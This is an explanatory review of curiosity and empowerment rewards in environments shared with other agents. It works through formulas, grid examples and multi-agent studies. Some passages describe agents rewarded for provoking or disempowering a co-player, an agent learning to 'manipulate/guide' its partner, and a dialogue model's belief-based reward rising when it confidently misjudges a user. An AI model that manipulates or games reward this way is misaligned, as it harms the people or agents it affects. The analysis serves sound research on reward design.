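# Curiosity and empowerment objectives in environments shared with other agents

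## Background: rewards for novelty, prediction and control, and what other agents change

Curiosity and empowerment objectives are rewards that a learning agent computes from its own experience rather than from an outside task. A curiosity objective rewards the agent for encountering something new or for learning to predict its surroundings better. An empowerment objective rewards it for having control over what happens next. Researchers have mostly studied both with a single agent in a maze, a video game or a simulated robot body. When a second agent shares the environment, it becomes part of what the first one explores, predicts or controls.

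### Agents, policies and rewards

These objectives come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state *s* of its environment and takes an action *a*. It then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability p(s′ | s, a). The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

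The scheme works badly when rewards are rare. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used a map of nine rooms from the video game Doom, in which the agent earns +1 for finding a vest and nothing for anything else. From the farthest room, even the best policy needs about 350 steps to reach the vest. An agent that wanders at random will rarely get there, and until it does, it can't tell which ways of acting are better. They therefore added a second reward, which the agent generates itself at every step, and trained the policy on the sum of the two. Sun, Qian and Miao (2022), in *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity*, call the reward from the environment extrinsic and the one the agent generates intrinsic.

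The same difficulty arises with language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes reasoning training in which typically only the final answer is rewarded for correctness, and the steps before it receive no reward. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes an intrinsic penalty for actions that return no new informative observation.

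Designers may also use intrinsic rewards because they don't yet know the task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open, because it could be useful later. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared 24 intrinsic objectives. Each agent first gathered experience using only an intrinsic reward, and the researchers then measured how well the resulting world model supported tasks that hadn't guided the exploration. On a suite of 25 simulated body-control tasks, many of the objectives matched agents trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting that the agents played from images, the best objective reached 51% of the performance of agents trained on the task.

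### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Most of these objectives borrow their units from information theory. The entropy of a random quantity X is the average uncertainty about its value before anyone looks:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, ten have about 3.32, and a certainty has none. Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after one has seen Y. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

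I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Mutual information is the number of bits of information that Y provides about X, and swapping X and Y doesn't change it. It equals the entropy H(X) when Y is a perfect copy of X, and zero when the two are independent.

A channel is any process that turns an input x into an output y with fixed probabilities p(y | x). How much information passes through depends partly on the sender: someone who always transmits the same letter conveys nothing, however good the line. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best possible use of the line:

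C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

### Four objectives and their formulas

- Prediction-error reward is larger the worse the agent predicted what it then observed. In the version of Pathak and colleagues, r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where φ(s′) is a numerical summary of the new state, φ̂(s′) is the agent's forecast of that summary, and η sets the scale.
- Information gain is the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, wrote it as r = KL( p(θ | history, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | history) ). Here θ stands for the unknown parameters of the agent's model of the world, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new belief lies from the old one.
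- Surprise minimization rewards familiar states. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, used r = log p̂(s), where p̂ is the agent's running estimate of how likely it is to be in each state.
- Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its future states: E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), computed from the current state s.

Prediction error and information gain are easy to confuse. An agent that knows a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, so it keeps receiving prediction-error reward even though each toss has an information gain of zero. The usual illustration is a television screen full of white noise. Surprise minimization, in contrast to both, rewards the agent for avoiding surprise. Berseth and colleagues defended it by arguing that realistic environments already supply plenty of novelty, some of it from other agents.

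Empowerment differs from novelty and prediction rewards because an agent can have a great deal of control over a place and learn nothing there. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a small example in which a machine has an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At startup the agent makes one permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off, or it can keep the display on, with digits that respond to its buttons by a rule the agent already knows. The live display provides one bit of empowerment at every display step. The paper proves that every empowerment-maximizing policy skips the inspection.

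### Having control and using it

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) traces E(s) to work by Klyubin and colleagues in 2005, who maximized over all distributions over the agent's possible action sequences, regardless of what the agent actually does. Effective empowerment is I(A; S′) under the policy the agent follows, without the maximum, so it can never exceed E(s).

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) use a hiker to illustrate the difference between empowerment and effective empowerment. A hiker who climbs to the peak, where every trail down is open, and stays there has high empowerment, while one who keeps setting off down different trails has high effective empowerment. An agent that maximizes E(s) therefore looks for positions with many exits but may never take one. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) explain in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge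 Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the maximizing policy in E(s) is a way to score the state, not a model of what anyone will do there.

Ji and colleagues found partial support for waiting at the peak when the task is unknown. They proved that, in worlds with finitely many states, E(s) is a lower bound on how well an agent can adapt to a new reward, provided that the possible rewards favor no particular direction. The guarantee fails in continuous worlds, where a state can have unlimited empowerment and give almost no help with the task that arrives. Large experiments are recent. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained empowerment maximizers in a version of Crafter, a survival game with 17 possible actions. The agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

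Empowerment values depend heavily on two design choices, one of which is the horizon, the number of actions considered together. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes an environment that shows 0 after the first action and, after the second, shows whether the two actions differed. Neither action has a measurable effect when considered one step at a time, but the pair carries one bit. In a 10-by-10 maze that Salge and colleagues reproduce, empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which means that the agent can reach 11 cells from the worst position and 46 from the best.

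The other choice is the sensor, the part of the future state that counts as output. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the sensor an explicit component of the definition, where it determines what the agent seeks to control. Salge and colleagues illustrate the effect with a box that the agent can push. Empowerment is higher near the box if the agent senses the box, but the same in every cell if it doesn't, even though the agent can move the box just as easily. Likewise, being able to push another agent around raises empowerment only if the sensor registers where that agent ends up.

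### A worked example on a grid

Salge and colleagues show that when outcomes are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states an agent can reach. An agent on a grid that can move north, south, east or west, each to a different cell, therefore has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

A co-player, meaning another agent that acts and may learn in the same environment, can block some of the moves. A blocked move leaves the agent where it is. With two moves blocked, three outcomes remain (two cells, or staying put), and empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. To reach that figure, the agent must make the three outcomes equally likely by choosing each open move a third of the time and a blocked move the remaining third. If it instead picks among the four moves uniformly at random, it stays put half the time, and its effective empowerment is 1.5 bits.

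| Moves blocked | Distinct outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment, moves picked at random (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the first blocked move does not reduce empowerment, because the agent loses access to one cell but gains the option of standing still. If it already had a "stay" action, its empowerment would start at log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits, and every blocked move would reduce it.

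### What co-players change

Walls block moves too. Co-players differ from walls, first, in that they respond. When two agents act at once, the next state depends on both actions, and the channel for the first agent contains the other's policy. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write this as an average. With b for the co-player's action and π_co for its policy,

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ over b of π_co(b | s) · p(s′ | s, a, b)

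An agent's empowerment therefore depends on how its co-player behaves. Suppose the co-player on the grid can reverse the agent's moves, turning north into south and east into west. If the co-player always does so, the agent keeps its 2 bits, since its four moves still lead to four different cells. If the co-player flips a coin each time to decide whether to reverse the move, the agent's choice determines only the axis of movement, and its empowerment falls to 1 bit. The agent loses control because the co-player is unpredictable, so an empowerment maximizer has a reason to prefer co-players whose reactions it can predict.

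Another agent's responsiveness can itself become a source of reward. Belikov imagines two agents that exchange messages, one of which gives a fixed reply to each message. With 16 possible messages, the sender can have 4 bits of empowerment over the replies, whether or not the messages mean anything.

Second, co-players learn. The probabilities p(s′ | s, a) above hold only while π_co stays fixed. When the co-player changes its policy, the first agent's previously accurate forecasts go wrong and its settled beliefs need updating. Changes in the first agent's policy affect the co-player in the same way, because each agent is part of the other's environment. An agent rewarded for surprise can therefore keep producing surprises through how it treats a co-player, which it could not do with a wall or a falling leaf.

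Finally, co-players have options of their own, but none of the four formulas includes a term for those options. The formulas treat a co-player only as something to forecast or as part of the channel. The effect on the co-player depends on the setting. In some of the cases that Salge and colleagues summarize, one agent can gain empowerment only if the other loses some, while in others, agents that each maximize only their own empowerment all end up with plenty of it.

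### Three effects on a co-player, in measurable terms

An agent's objective can lead it to affect a co-player even if the objective has no term for the co-player. Three effects matter most, and each requires comparison with a stated reference policy, such as one in which the agent stands still.

An agent unsettles a co-player when the co-player's behavior becomes more variable or its learning fails. Greater variability shows up as a rise in H(B | s), the entropy of the co-player's actions in a given state. When learning fails, the co-player's reward on its own task levels off lower than it does under the reference policy, or never levels off.

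An agent makes a co-player more predictable when it lowers H(B | s), the entropy of the co-player's action B in state s. If the co-player used to choose evenly among four moves and now always makes the same one, this entropy has fallen from 2 bits to zero.

Capturing options means that the co-player's empowerment falls or comes to serve another agent. A fall relative to the reference policy is disempowerment, and the grid shows how to count it. The second form is harder to identify because the co-player may still be able to reach as many outcomes as before, while the first agent's choices increasingly determine which ones it reaches. The mutual information between the first agent's action and the co-player's next action measures this dependence. Willing cooperation also produces it, so the comparison must also include the co-player's success at its own task.

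An experiment needs to measure both behavioral entropy and empowerment, because one can be high while the other is low. A co-player on open ground that can move in four directions but always walks north has a behavioral entropy of zero and an empowerment of 2 bits. If it is boxed in on all four sides and tries moves at random, its behavioral entropy is 2 bits and its empowerment is zero. An experimenter who logged only the entropy of its moves would mistake the free agent for the controlled one.

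## Rewards for novelty and prediction error: when a co-player is the source of surprise

When a co-player is present, much of an agent's prediction error comes from that co-player's behavior. A prediction-error reward can lead the agent to seek the co-player out, provoke it, play along with it or ignore it, depending on what the agent predicts and how the co-player reacts.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, step by step

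The idea dates from 1990, when Schmidhuber designed a system in which one neural network chose actions and a second predicted their consequences, as he describes in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2019). Training reduced the second network's errors and rewarded the first network for them, so the first kept looking for actions whose results the second could not yet predict.

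The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Pathak and colleagues built in 2017 for the Doom map described above, became a common starting point for later methods. It computes its reward in four steps:

1. An encoder network turns the images of the current state s and the next state s′ into two lists of 288 numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′), called features.
2. An inverse model receives both lists and guesses which action a the agent took in between. Training adjusts the inverse model and the encoder together to make this guess more accurate.
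3. A forward model receives φ(s) and a, and forecasts the features of the next state. The forecast is φ̂(s′).
4. The reward follows from the squared distance between this forecast and φ(s′), by the formula given earlier. Training also reduces this distance, so a transition that the agent has met many times earns it less and less.

The inverse model determines what the features contain. An agent that forecast raw pixels would earn reward forever by watching leaves move in a breeze. Leaves do not help the inverse model infer which action the agent took, so training does not tend to preserve them in φ. To test this, Pathak and colleagues covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise and placed the agent 270 steps from the vest. The agent with learned features achieved a perfect score. A version that forecast pixels did much worse, although it had learned the same task without the noise.

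### Where another agent falls

Pathak and colleagues sorted everything that can change an agent's observations into three groups: things the agent controls, things it can't control but that can affect it, and things it can't control and that don't affect it. They wanted features to cover the first two groups and leave out the third. Their example for the second group was a vehicle driven by another agent, but they also counted other agents as distractions when their motion is hard to predict and irrelevant to the goal. A co-player can therefore belong to the second or third group, and one that reacts to the agent is also partly under its control.

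The inverse model only approximates this sorting, because it preserves whatever helps to identify the agent's own action. A car whose path doesn't depend on the agent's actions provides no such help, even if it is about to hit the agent. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) noted in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that the features may miss important parts of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect. A co-player that flinches when the agent steps toward it does help. The features are therefore more likely to drop a co-player that ignores the agent than one that reacts to it and so can be provoked.

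### The unpredictable television

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, distinguished four causes of large prediction errors: the agent has seen few similar cases, the outcome is random, the model lacks necessary information or is too simple, or training has failed to find the best available forecast. Exploration is useful in the first case. If the outcome is random, as with the television noise mentioned earlier, more experience doesn't remove the error, so the agent keeps receiving the reward.

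In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues defined the reward as surprisal, r = −log p(φ(s′) | s, a), of which the squared error is a special case. Even with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy of the transition, so the agent will seek out the most random transitions it can find. They tested this by adding a television to a maze of nine rooms, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently in long runs.

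The same effect can occur in a game without a television. In an experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the simulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent rewarded for prediction error ended up walking back and forth between two rooms, because near the doorway it could not predict whether one more step would carry it across. Its mean score was 400.

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues proposed instead, scored 8,152 on the same game. A network with fixed, random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the reward. The agent no longer has to predict what comes next, so a coin toss stops producing reward once the agent has seen both faces often enough. A screen that keeps showing new pictures is harder to deal with because each picture is new.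 In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent using random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent trained to reach a specified goal.

Schmidhuber's own remedy, from 1991, was to reward improvement in the forecasts instead of their error, which is related to information gain. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests exploration methods on a 30-by-30 grid, half of which displays random images, and *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) raises the same difficulty for agents built on language models. Developers also use novelty rewards to make automated testers of language models vary their attempts.

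### Why a co-player can be harder to ignore than a television

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on by pressing a button. A co-player can resemble both, because it moves about unprompted and also responds to what the agent does. The inverse model could filter out the white noise in the Doom test because that noise did not depend on the agent's actions, whereas a co-player's reactions do.

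Even a co-player that follows strict rules can look random. Kim, Choi and Han (2022), in *Strangeness-driven Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two drones that have the same view and take the same action, but whose next views differ because their neighbors moved differently. Neither drone could tell from its view what its neighbor was about to do. A co-player may also change its habits as it learns, unlike a television, whose randomness stays the same from day to day.

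Suppose an agent is rewarded for surprise, and at each step it either leaves a co-player alone or blocks its path. When left alone, the co-player always continues its work, so the surprise is −log₂ 1 = 0 bits. When blocked, it retreats or pushes back with equal probability, so the surprise is −log₂ ½ = 1 bit. If each step's reward counts 99% as much as the previous step's, blocking the co-player forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 bits, and leaving it alone is worth nothing. Squared error gives the same ranking. With the two responses to blocking coded as 0 and 1, the best forecast is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 every time.

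How long the reward lasts depends on the co-player:

| How the co-player responds when blocked | Surprise at first (bits) | Average surprise after long experience (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, half and half | 1 | 1 |
| Alternates; the agent can see or remember the last response | 1 | 0 |
| Alternates; the agent has no record of the last response | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats its last response 90% of the time, otherwise switches; the agent can see or remember the last response | 1 | 0.47 |
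| Learns to ignore the agent and carry on | 1 | 0 |

A fixed rule stops producing reward once the agent has learned it, provided the agent has the information the rule depends on. Without that information, the rule's outcome is as unpredictable to the agent as a coin toss. The co-player in the fourth row changes its habit without warning. An agent that knows the odds receives 0.15 bits for each repetition and 3.32 bits for each switch, so its average reward never falls to zero. A co-player that learned to do the opposite of what the agent expected would produce even more reward for a while. If the agent forecast "retreat" with 90% confidence and was wrong every time, it would receive 3.32 bits per provocation until its forecasts dropped to even odds. Adaptation can also end the provocation, as the last row shows.

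The agent blocks the co-player only if no other available behavior yields more reward. A room full of new objects that yields 5 bits per step will draw it away, but once the novelty has worn off, the co-player's single bit may be the largest surprise left. A task reward can also restrain the agent. When Burda and colleagues combined task and curiosity rewards in their large-scale study, they gave curiosity a weight of 0.01. At that weight, provoking the co-player for one bit isn't worthwhile if it reduces the agent's task reward by more than 0.01.

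Under a reference policy that leaves the co-player alone, the entropy of the co-player's behavior is 0 bits. Blocking the co-player raises it to 1 bit, and this increase is one of the signs of an unsettled co-player described earlier.

Burda and colleagues saw loosely similar behavior in agents trained with random network distillation. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often kept returning to dangerous objects, for instance by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggested that such moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience. The skull is a scripted object with no interests of its own, so the behavior shows only that a novelty reward can keep an agent near something risky long after the task has stopped giving it a reason to be there.

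### Two curious players in Pong

Two curious agents can learn to keep a competitive game going, although the example might suggest that they would make things difficult for each other. In the one well-known experiment that put two such agents in a competitive game, Burda and colleagues had them control the paddles in Pong, with no reward for winning points. Rallies grew longer over training, until they lasted so long that the game emulator broke down and began cycling through random background colors.

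The agents earned more reward by continuing to play than by losing. The researchers had removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so losing was just another transition, back to an opening position that the agents had seen many times and could predict well. Keeping the ball in play produced less familiar positions, so each player's supply of surprise depended on the other returning the ball. A single curious agent showed the same preference when it played Pong against the built-in opponent. Its games became longer while its score leveled off, which the researchers interpreted as maximizing bounces rather than points.

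The result is weaker evidence about provocation than it may seem. The two players shared the first layers of one network, and the researchers treated the pair as a single agent that chose a joint action. If the forward model received that joint action, as the general formula implies, its input included both paddles' moves, so neither player could surprise the other by its choice of move. Pong also gives a player few ways to treat the other badly, and the researchers measured only how long the games lasted.

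Curiosity would reward different behavior in other games. If every point in Pong began on a new, randomly generated court, missing the ball would be the quickest way to see something new. An opponent can also block the agent from unexplored areas. In *Super Mario Bros.*, Pathak and colleagues' agent learned to kill and dodge enemies without any reward for doing so. They suggested that this happened because an agent killed early sees only a small part of the level and soon loses its curiosity about that part. The enemies were scripted, but the reward function would have been the same if they had been learning agents.

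Curiosity does not always lead to competent play. In the large-scale study, a curious agent sometimes did worse than one acting at random on two of the 48 Atari games, *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. The researchers suspected that curiosity helps in games because human designers tend to put new sights where players make progress. *Deceptive Games* (2018) points out that someone could just as well design a game that punishes exploration.

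### Two modules that bet against each other

The Pong players were rewarded for surprising positions that they produced together, but in Schmidhuber's 1997 design, one side gains from the other's surprise. The two sides are modules within a single agent, called the left brain and the right brain. Together they compose an experiment, a short program that acts on the world and ends in a yes or a no. If the modules predict different outcomes, they can agree to run the experiment, and the one that is wrong loses a stake to the one that is right.

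Suppose the stake is 1 and an experiment comes out "yes" nine times in ten. If the left module has learned this and the right module predicts "no", the left module earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 per bet until the right module learns better. On a fair coin, neither module can expect a profit. Schmidhuber expects both modules to lose interest in outcomes that both can predict and in outcomes that neither can, so the scheme avoids the television problem. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes the baseline for novelty as whatever the opponent already knows. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) was inspired by the scheme and kept its use of several predictive models that can disagree.

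In this scheme, a module earns reward for surprising the other only when the other could have predicted the outcome, which rules out the endless coin-toss provocations in the earlier example. Losing a bet gives the surprised module a reason to learn. It can also refuse a bet, whereas a co-player whose path is blocked never agreed to the experiment. But because each module earns reward from the other's ignorance, neither gains by sharing what it knows before the bet.

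### Curiosity in cooperative teams

Most experiments with several curious agents used teams that shared a reward, and measured only the team's score or how often it won. Neither these experiments nor those with Pong, Mario and *Montezuma's Revenge* measured harm to a co-player, such as a teammate losing options or failing to learn because another member kept disturbing it.

Researchers working on teams of agents worried mainly about duplicated effort. In a search-and-rescue mission, agents that each explore what is new to them may all search the same rooms. In *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Iqbal and Sha (2019) therefore computed how novel each agent's observation was to every member of the team, and combined the results in several ways. The "minimum" method rewards an agent only for places that are new to everyone. The "covering" method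 rewards it for places newer to it than to the average member. The "burrowing" method rewards it for places less new to it than to the average member, which keeps it exploring one region until it reaches a dead end.

Iqbal and Sha required that the reward under any such rule not rise when a place becomes more familiar to a teammate, and that it approach zero when the place holds nothing new for the agent, even if it is still new to the others. The best rule differed from task to task, so they trained a controller to choose among the rules, and it did at least as well as the best single rule.

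Delos Reyes, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Agent Exploration with Mixed Objectives*, showed how much the choice between individual and joint curiosity rewards can matter. Their agents had to reach either one shared landmark or two different ones, and earned a task reward only when all of them were in place at once. The individual curiosity reward was an agent's error in predicting its own next observation, and the joint reward was a shared model's error in predicting the next observations of all agents. The mixed method gave each agent the sum of an individual and a joint error.

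| Curiosity reward | Same landmark, 2 agents | Same landmark, 4 agents | Different landmarks, 2 agents | Different landmarks, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Individual | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Joint | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Minimum | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Mixed | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The numbers are normalized team rewards. With four agents and different landmarks, teams with individual curiosity earned about half as much as teams without curiosity, and teams with joint curiosity earned even less. The margins of error are wide, often 0.2 or more, and each four-agent figure comes from only five runs, so the small differences mean little. Still, we clearly can't assume that adding curiosity to a team is harmless, even if team reward is all that matters.

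One likely reason is that teammates are unpredictable, and researchers have tried several ways to handle this. Kim and colleagues' "strangeness" reward measures how badly a network with a memory of past observations reconstructs the observation the agent has just reached, plus a similar error for the state of the whole team. It avoids forecasting from the agent's current observation and action, because teammates' choices make that forecast unreliable. Teams using strangeness learned to win on three difficult maps of the combat game *StarCraft* where teams using the Intrinsic Curiosity Module failed to learn. A teammate's choice can still lead the agent to an unfamiliar observation, but such observations stop producing a reward once they become familiar.

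*Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses another method to avoid rewarding an agent for what its teammates do independently. It estimates how much the agent's own action changed the distribution of the next state, compared with a counterfactual, and rewards only that contribution.

In *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (Jiang, Ding and Lu, 2024), agents share how novel their current observations are, and each receives a bonus when its action influenced how much novelty its teammates later encountered. The method improved team scores in three environments with rare rewards. Because the bonus depends on how much novelty a teammate encounters, an agent can receive the same bonus for leading a teammate somewhere merely strange as for leading it somewhere useful.

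*Wonder Wins Ways* (Pan, Liu and Wang, 2025) is the most direct treatment of teammates as a source of noise. Each agent has a model of what the agents around it intend to do, which is used to adjust its curiosity reward. The method gives this model little weight while it is still unreliable. On six of the 15 tasks tested, a curiosity method designed for single agents, which takes no account of other agents' intentions, scored lower than the same learning algorithm without curiosity. The version with a model of intentions scored higher than that algorithm on all 15.

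Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to distraction. Agents with the single-agent method still reacted to their teammates' behavior as if it were new late in training. On the Balance task, the contribution per agent under that method was 12.3 with two agents, 13.7 with four, and 12.1 with eight. With the model of intentions, it rose from 14.4 to 17.3. The adjusted reward typically rose sharply when two agents met, and these agents crossed paths more often than agents without curiosity. The researchers interpret this as approaching teammates to learn from watching them.

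## Rewards for learning about another agent: questions, probes and being understood

Rewards for information gain or for learning progress, meaning improvement in an agent's forecasts, fall to zero once the agent has nothing left to learn. The agent therefore has no incentive to keep provoking a random co-player indefinitely. It still earns reward by provoking a co-player whose reactions it hasn't yet worked out, or by questioning a person it doesn't yet understand.

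### Why noise loses its appeal and a learnable co-player keeps it

Let Θ be what the agent doesn't know about its co-player, and O what it observes after a probe. The expected information gain from the probe is the mutual information I(Θ; O). The co-player that reacts to a block at random gave the agent 100 bits of prediction-error reward, but the expected information gain from probing it is zero once the agent knows the odds of each reaction.

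Now suppose the co-player either always retreats when blocked or always pushes back, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. The first block reveals which it does and yields 1 bit, so a second block yields nothing. But the agent has to interfere once, because watching the co-player work undisturbed would never reveal how it reacts to a block.

If the co-player follows its habit only 90% of the time, the first block yields 0.53 bits on average and the second 0.21, and the total approaches 1 bit with further blocks. The agent therefore has a reason to block an erratic co-player several times, whereas a single block would reveal a consistent co-player's habit. The agent's expected total can never exceed H(Θ), its initial uncertainty.

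That ceiling holds only while Θ is fixed. If a co-player adopts a new habit every morning, the agent can learn a new bit every day. If the designer includes the co-player's momentary mood in Θ, the agent also gains information from every change of mood, even when one mood reveals nothing about the next.

Beliefs about Θ are hard to compute in large environments, so some researchers reward reductions in a model's prediction error instead. In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) placed a curious agent at the center of a simulated room where plain spheres behaved differently in each quarter. Depending on the set-up, the spheres stood still, moved back and forth, wandered at random, approached objects, chased or copied one another, or played peekaboo. The agent could only turn to look, and it saw at most one behavior at a time.

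With learning progress as its reward, the agent directed its attention to behavior that was complex but learnable. Its forecasts were better than those of agents using random network distillation or disagreement between models, and it paid less attention to the lifelike spheres once it could predict them. The spheres were scripted and had nothing at stake, and the agent could probe them only by looking. Looking could still change the behavior being studied, since the peekaboo sphere hid behind a toy when the agent looked at it and came out when the agent looked away.

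### Two agents on a circle

Being learnable may not be enough to make a co-player attractive. *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) simulates the perceptual crossing task, which psychologists use to study how people detect one another through very little contact. Two agents move around a circle. An agent receives the same signal whether it crosses the other agent, the other's "shadow" (a point at a fixed distance from the other agent) or a stationary object of its own. Both agents receive the signal only when they meet each other. Human pairs spend most of their time interacting with each other, and the simulations tested which rewards would lead artificial agents to do the same.

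Each agent had a network that forecast whether the next step would bring a crossing, with confidence p. The curiosity reward was

r = 1 − p if the forecast was right, and r = pⁿ if it was wrong.

With n = 2, the agent receives a reward of 0.1 when a forecast made with 90% confidence comes true and 0.81 when it fails. The agent therefore gets the most reward by finding situations where its predictor assigns high confidence to an outcome and then making that prediction fail.

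Agents with this reward alone developed no overall preference for each other. They sought each other out briefly early in training, but the preference then disappeared. Fernando and colleagues attribute this to weak spots that every predictor has, which an agent can exploit as easily with a stationary object as with a partner.

This is evidence about one formula more than about curiosity in general. An agent that predicts a coin toss with 50% confidence earns 0.5 when right and 0.25 when wrong (again with n = 2), so it averages 0.375 per toss for as long as it keeps tossing. The formula therefore still rewards the agent for seeking out noise, which a reward for learning would not do.

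The researchers then replaced curiosity with three versions of a drive to be understood:

- Imitation rewarded an agent when a pattern of crossings that it had produced came back to it while it stood still. It also rewarded the agent for reproducing a pattern it had just felt.
- Influence and impressionability rewarded recent growth in two quantities, the mutual information between the agent's actions and what it felt next, and the mutual information between what it felt and its own next actions.
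- Anticipation used the same reward but delayed every action by two steps, so that an agent could respond in time only by expecting what its partner would do.

All three led the agents to spend more time with each other than with objects or shadows. A stationary object gave them no reward because it never responded. Removing the reward for impressionability did not change how often the agents met, because they learned to take turns influencing each other.

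The drive to be understood did make a difference when one agent needed the other's cooperation. In a further task, the first agent earned +1 for every step its partner spent in the correct half of the circle and −1 for every step in the wrong half. Only the first agent knew which half was correct, and the partner earned nothing for being in either. The partner didn't cooperate without the drive to be understood, but when the drive was added, the first agent learned to draw its partner to the correct half by interacting with it there. Drawing the partner there was harder when both agents were driven only to influence and not to be influenced.

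Fernando and colleagues present the result as cooperation, but also describe the first agent as learning to "manipulate/guide" its partner. The experiment can't distinguish cooperation from manipulation, because the partner had no task of its own and lost nothing by going where the first agent led it. If the partner had been earning a reward in the other half, the same attraction to interaction could have pulled it away from its own task.

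### What a question is worth

A question is a probe that a person can answer. Suppose an assistant believes its user belongs to one of four equally likely types, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. A question that two of the types would answer "yes" and the other two "no" leaves two candidates, so it yields 1 bit. A second question that distinguishes between those two yields the last bit.

| Question | Expected information gain (bits) |
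|---|---|
| Each type gives a different answer | 2 |
| Two types say yes, two say no | 1 |
| One type says yes, three say no | 0.81 |
| Two say yes, two say no, but one reply in ten is wrong | 0.53 |
| Every type gives the same answer, or answers at random | 0 |

The calculation does not depend on what the question is about. If the types differ in their medical history, asking for a diagnosis may be worth 2 bits, while asking about preferred mealtimes is worth 1.

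Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward that reflects people's judgments, but in long conversations that reward may arrive only at the end. Wan, Wu and colleagues added a reward at every turn for improvement in the model's belief about the user's type.

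The researchers tested the curiosity reward in two settings with simulated users. In Education Dialogue, a teacher adapts to a student. In Exercise Recommendation, the model acts as a health advisor, asks about the user over several turns, then picks a fitness strategy. It succeeds only if the strategy matches the one determined by the user's profile, which the researchers defined in advance. The starting model succeeded 54% of the time, and ordinary multi-turn training raised this to 68.5%. The curiosity reward improved personalization further.

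"Improvement in belief" can be defined in several ways, and the definition affects what reward a model can gain from misjudging someone. The table compares four rewards in three situations. In the first, the user is type A, but the model's belief has moved from an even spread over four types to 97% on type B. In the second, there are only two types, and the belief swings from 90% on A, the true type, to 90% on B and back. In the third, the belief is already 97% on the true type and stays there for one more turn.

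| Reward at each turn | Confident mistake | Swing and return | One more turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the probability of the true type | −0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in entropy | +1.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Divergence of the new belief from the old | +1.76 | +5.07 | 0 |
| Probability of the true type, whether or not it rose | +0.01 | +1 | +0.97 |

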